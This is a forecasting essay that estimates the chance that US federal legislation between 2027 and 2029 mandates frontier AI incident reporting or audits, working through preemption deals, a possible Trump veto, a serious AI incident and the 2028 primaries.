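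A federal law enacted between 3 January 2027 and 3 January 2029 could require frontier developers to report incidents or accept outside tests or audits. The closest published forecast is older and covers a broader question. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 35 per cent chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. By November, the figure had fallen to 25 per cent. After the election, Lawfare judged that a federal standard is possible.

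The base rate for comparable measures is 29 per cent. Democratic control of both chambers is a reason for a higher forecast, because Republican leaders can no longer keep a bill off the floor. But each of the four measures that succeeded had a president willing to sign it, and Trump has not supported compulsory oversight. The probabilities in the table are all inferences rather than market prices, and are divided by whether supporters of audits accept preemption in return.

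| Path | Chance of this path | Chance that a bill then reaches Trump | Chance that it then becomes law | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits traded for preemption | 25% | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| No trade | 75% | 30% | 40% | 9% |
| Total | | | | 21% |

The total of 21 per cent is below the base rate because the likely veto outweighs the Democrats' control of the agenda. Changing any one of these estimates by 10 points moves the total by only about two to four points, but the total could still be badly wrong if several of them err in the same direction.

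### If preemption is traded for audits

A trade would enlarge the coalition of business-minded Republicans, Democrats who accept a strong federal standard, and developers that want one set of rules. It would break the alliance between populist Republicans and Democrats that defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025, because some of those Democrats would vote to override state laws. If talks fail, that alliance should hold, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's small group would probably split over whose version to support.

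Past experience gives some reason to expect a deal. Fu and Phillips-Robins' review for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that federal action is most likely after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. Congress may now be in that period, although the state laws on frontier AI conflict less than their number suggests. Recent attempts give reason to doubt a deal. Before the 2025 defence bill, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the most likely result was no deal, and it has been right so far. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a three-year freeze on state laws in June, but the proposal did not last through the summer.

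There is no market price for preemption in the new Congress, so the 25 per cent estimate is inferred from this mixed record. The earliest new evidence will be the text that Obernolte and Trahan reintroduce in 2027. A joint bill with a federal ceiling should raise the estimate to perhaps 40 per cent, while separate bills should lower it to about 15 per cent.

### If Trump signs, or vetoes

Experts disagree about whether Trump would sign a bill. Leicht thought in January that he probably would, because vetoing a rare agreement in Congress would embarrass Vice President JD Vance as a presidential candidate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest law. Leicht was describing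 a bill with wide support in both parties, so his argument is much weaker for one that passes with 56 Democrats and four Republicans.

The estimates above imply that a bill that reaches Trump has a 56 per cent chance of becoming law. His signature would signal to Republican legislators and voters that they should support oversight, and the coalition could grow quickly. His signature would also strain his alliance with the investors who fund campaigns against strict rules. Supporters of a pause might leave the coalition if the bill had to be weakened to get his signature.

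A veto would bring Democrats and populist Republicans closer together while breaking up the cross-party group that passed the bill. Some Republicans who had voted for it would refuse to override their own president. Republicans helped override Trump's 2020 veto of a defence bill, but that precedent applies mainly to AI rules included in such a bill.

The earliest sign should come before the final vote, since the White House often publishes a statement on a bill that is about to reach the floor. A warning that advisers would recommend a veto is stronger evidence than anything Trump has posted about AI in general. Objections only to particular sections would suggest that he is negotiating.

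### If a serious incident occurs

A serious incident here means that, by mid-2028, a federal agency publicly blames a frontier model for several deaths or a prolonged failure of an essential service. There is no market price for this event. If the law had a 27 per cent chance after an incident and a 17 per cent chance without one, an inferred 40 per cent chance of an incident would fit the total above.

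The coalition for testing and shutdown powers would grow most, and its most likely recruits would be security-minded Republicans. The agreement between the White House and most congressional Republicans that voluntary measures are enough would be under the most strain. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, warns that a law written late and in response to a crisis could protect people poorly and still damage American competitiveness. If he is right, an incident might make a law more likely but also drive away supporters who wanted a carefully designed one.

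Without an incident, the present coalitions would probably change little, and attention could move to employment. Leicht told ChinaTalk that a small rise in unemployment, or sudden job losses in one industry or region, would be enough to make AI a major political issue. That would help a different coalition, which wants wage support or hiring subsidies and might not care about model audits. In a January essay, Leicht therefore advises supporters of frontier safety rules to connect them to issues the public already worries about.

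The earliest useful sign after an incident would be a Republican with no record on AI oversight sponsoring a bill, or a committee chair scheduling a markup within a few weeks.

### If the 2028 primaries reward sceptics

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, although he concedes that it did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues. The same poll in October 2028 could settle whether he is right, and AI probably has less than a 10 per cent chance of topping it. Leicht would object that such polls can miss voters' worries about AI, which may appear under jobs or inequality. Leicht may be right, but then no poll could show that McGuire's prediction had failed.

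Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, expects 2028 to be the first "AI election" but sees the parties converging on giving the public a stake in AI's wealth. A campaign about sharing profits could make AI a prominent issue and still do little for safety testing.

Potential candidates are already taking different positions on AI. NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* names Vance, Hawley, Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Leicht thinks Vance would have to defend the administration's record, which would let Hawley or Ron DeSantis attack him as too close to the industry. Newsom would risk losing donors in California if he turned sharply against AI. AllSides describes the likely Democratic candidates as mostly cautious, with Senator Chris Murphy an exception.

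If primary voters reward AI sceptics, the populist wings of both parties would grow. The Republican alliance between populists and technology investors would be the most likely to break, and members who write cross-party bills would lose influence, since a compromise leaves candidates with one less issue to campaign on. If voters reward optimists or ignore AI, moderate Democrats and business-minded Republicans would gain, while Democratic support for a pause would probably weaken. Some Democrats already argue for moving closer to the industry. Saunders discusses a report from the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group, that blames hostility to the industry for Democratic losses among working-class voters and young men.

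The record suggests that primary politics will reduce the chance of legislation, not end it as Leicht expects. Two of the four successful measures in the base rate became law in the second year of a Congress, and one of them, the TikTok law, passed in April of a presidential election year. About 12 of the 21 percentage points therefore belong in 2027 and nine in 2028, which is again an inference. The earliest sign will be what candidates say when they launch their campaigns, probably in the second half of 2027. If a sponsor of a cross-party AI bill enters the race and stops promoting the bill, that would be stronger evidence for Leicht's view than speeches against the industry.
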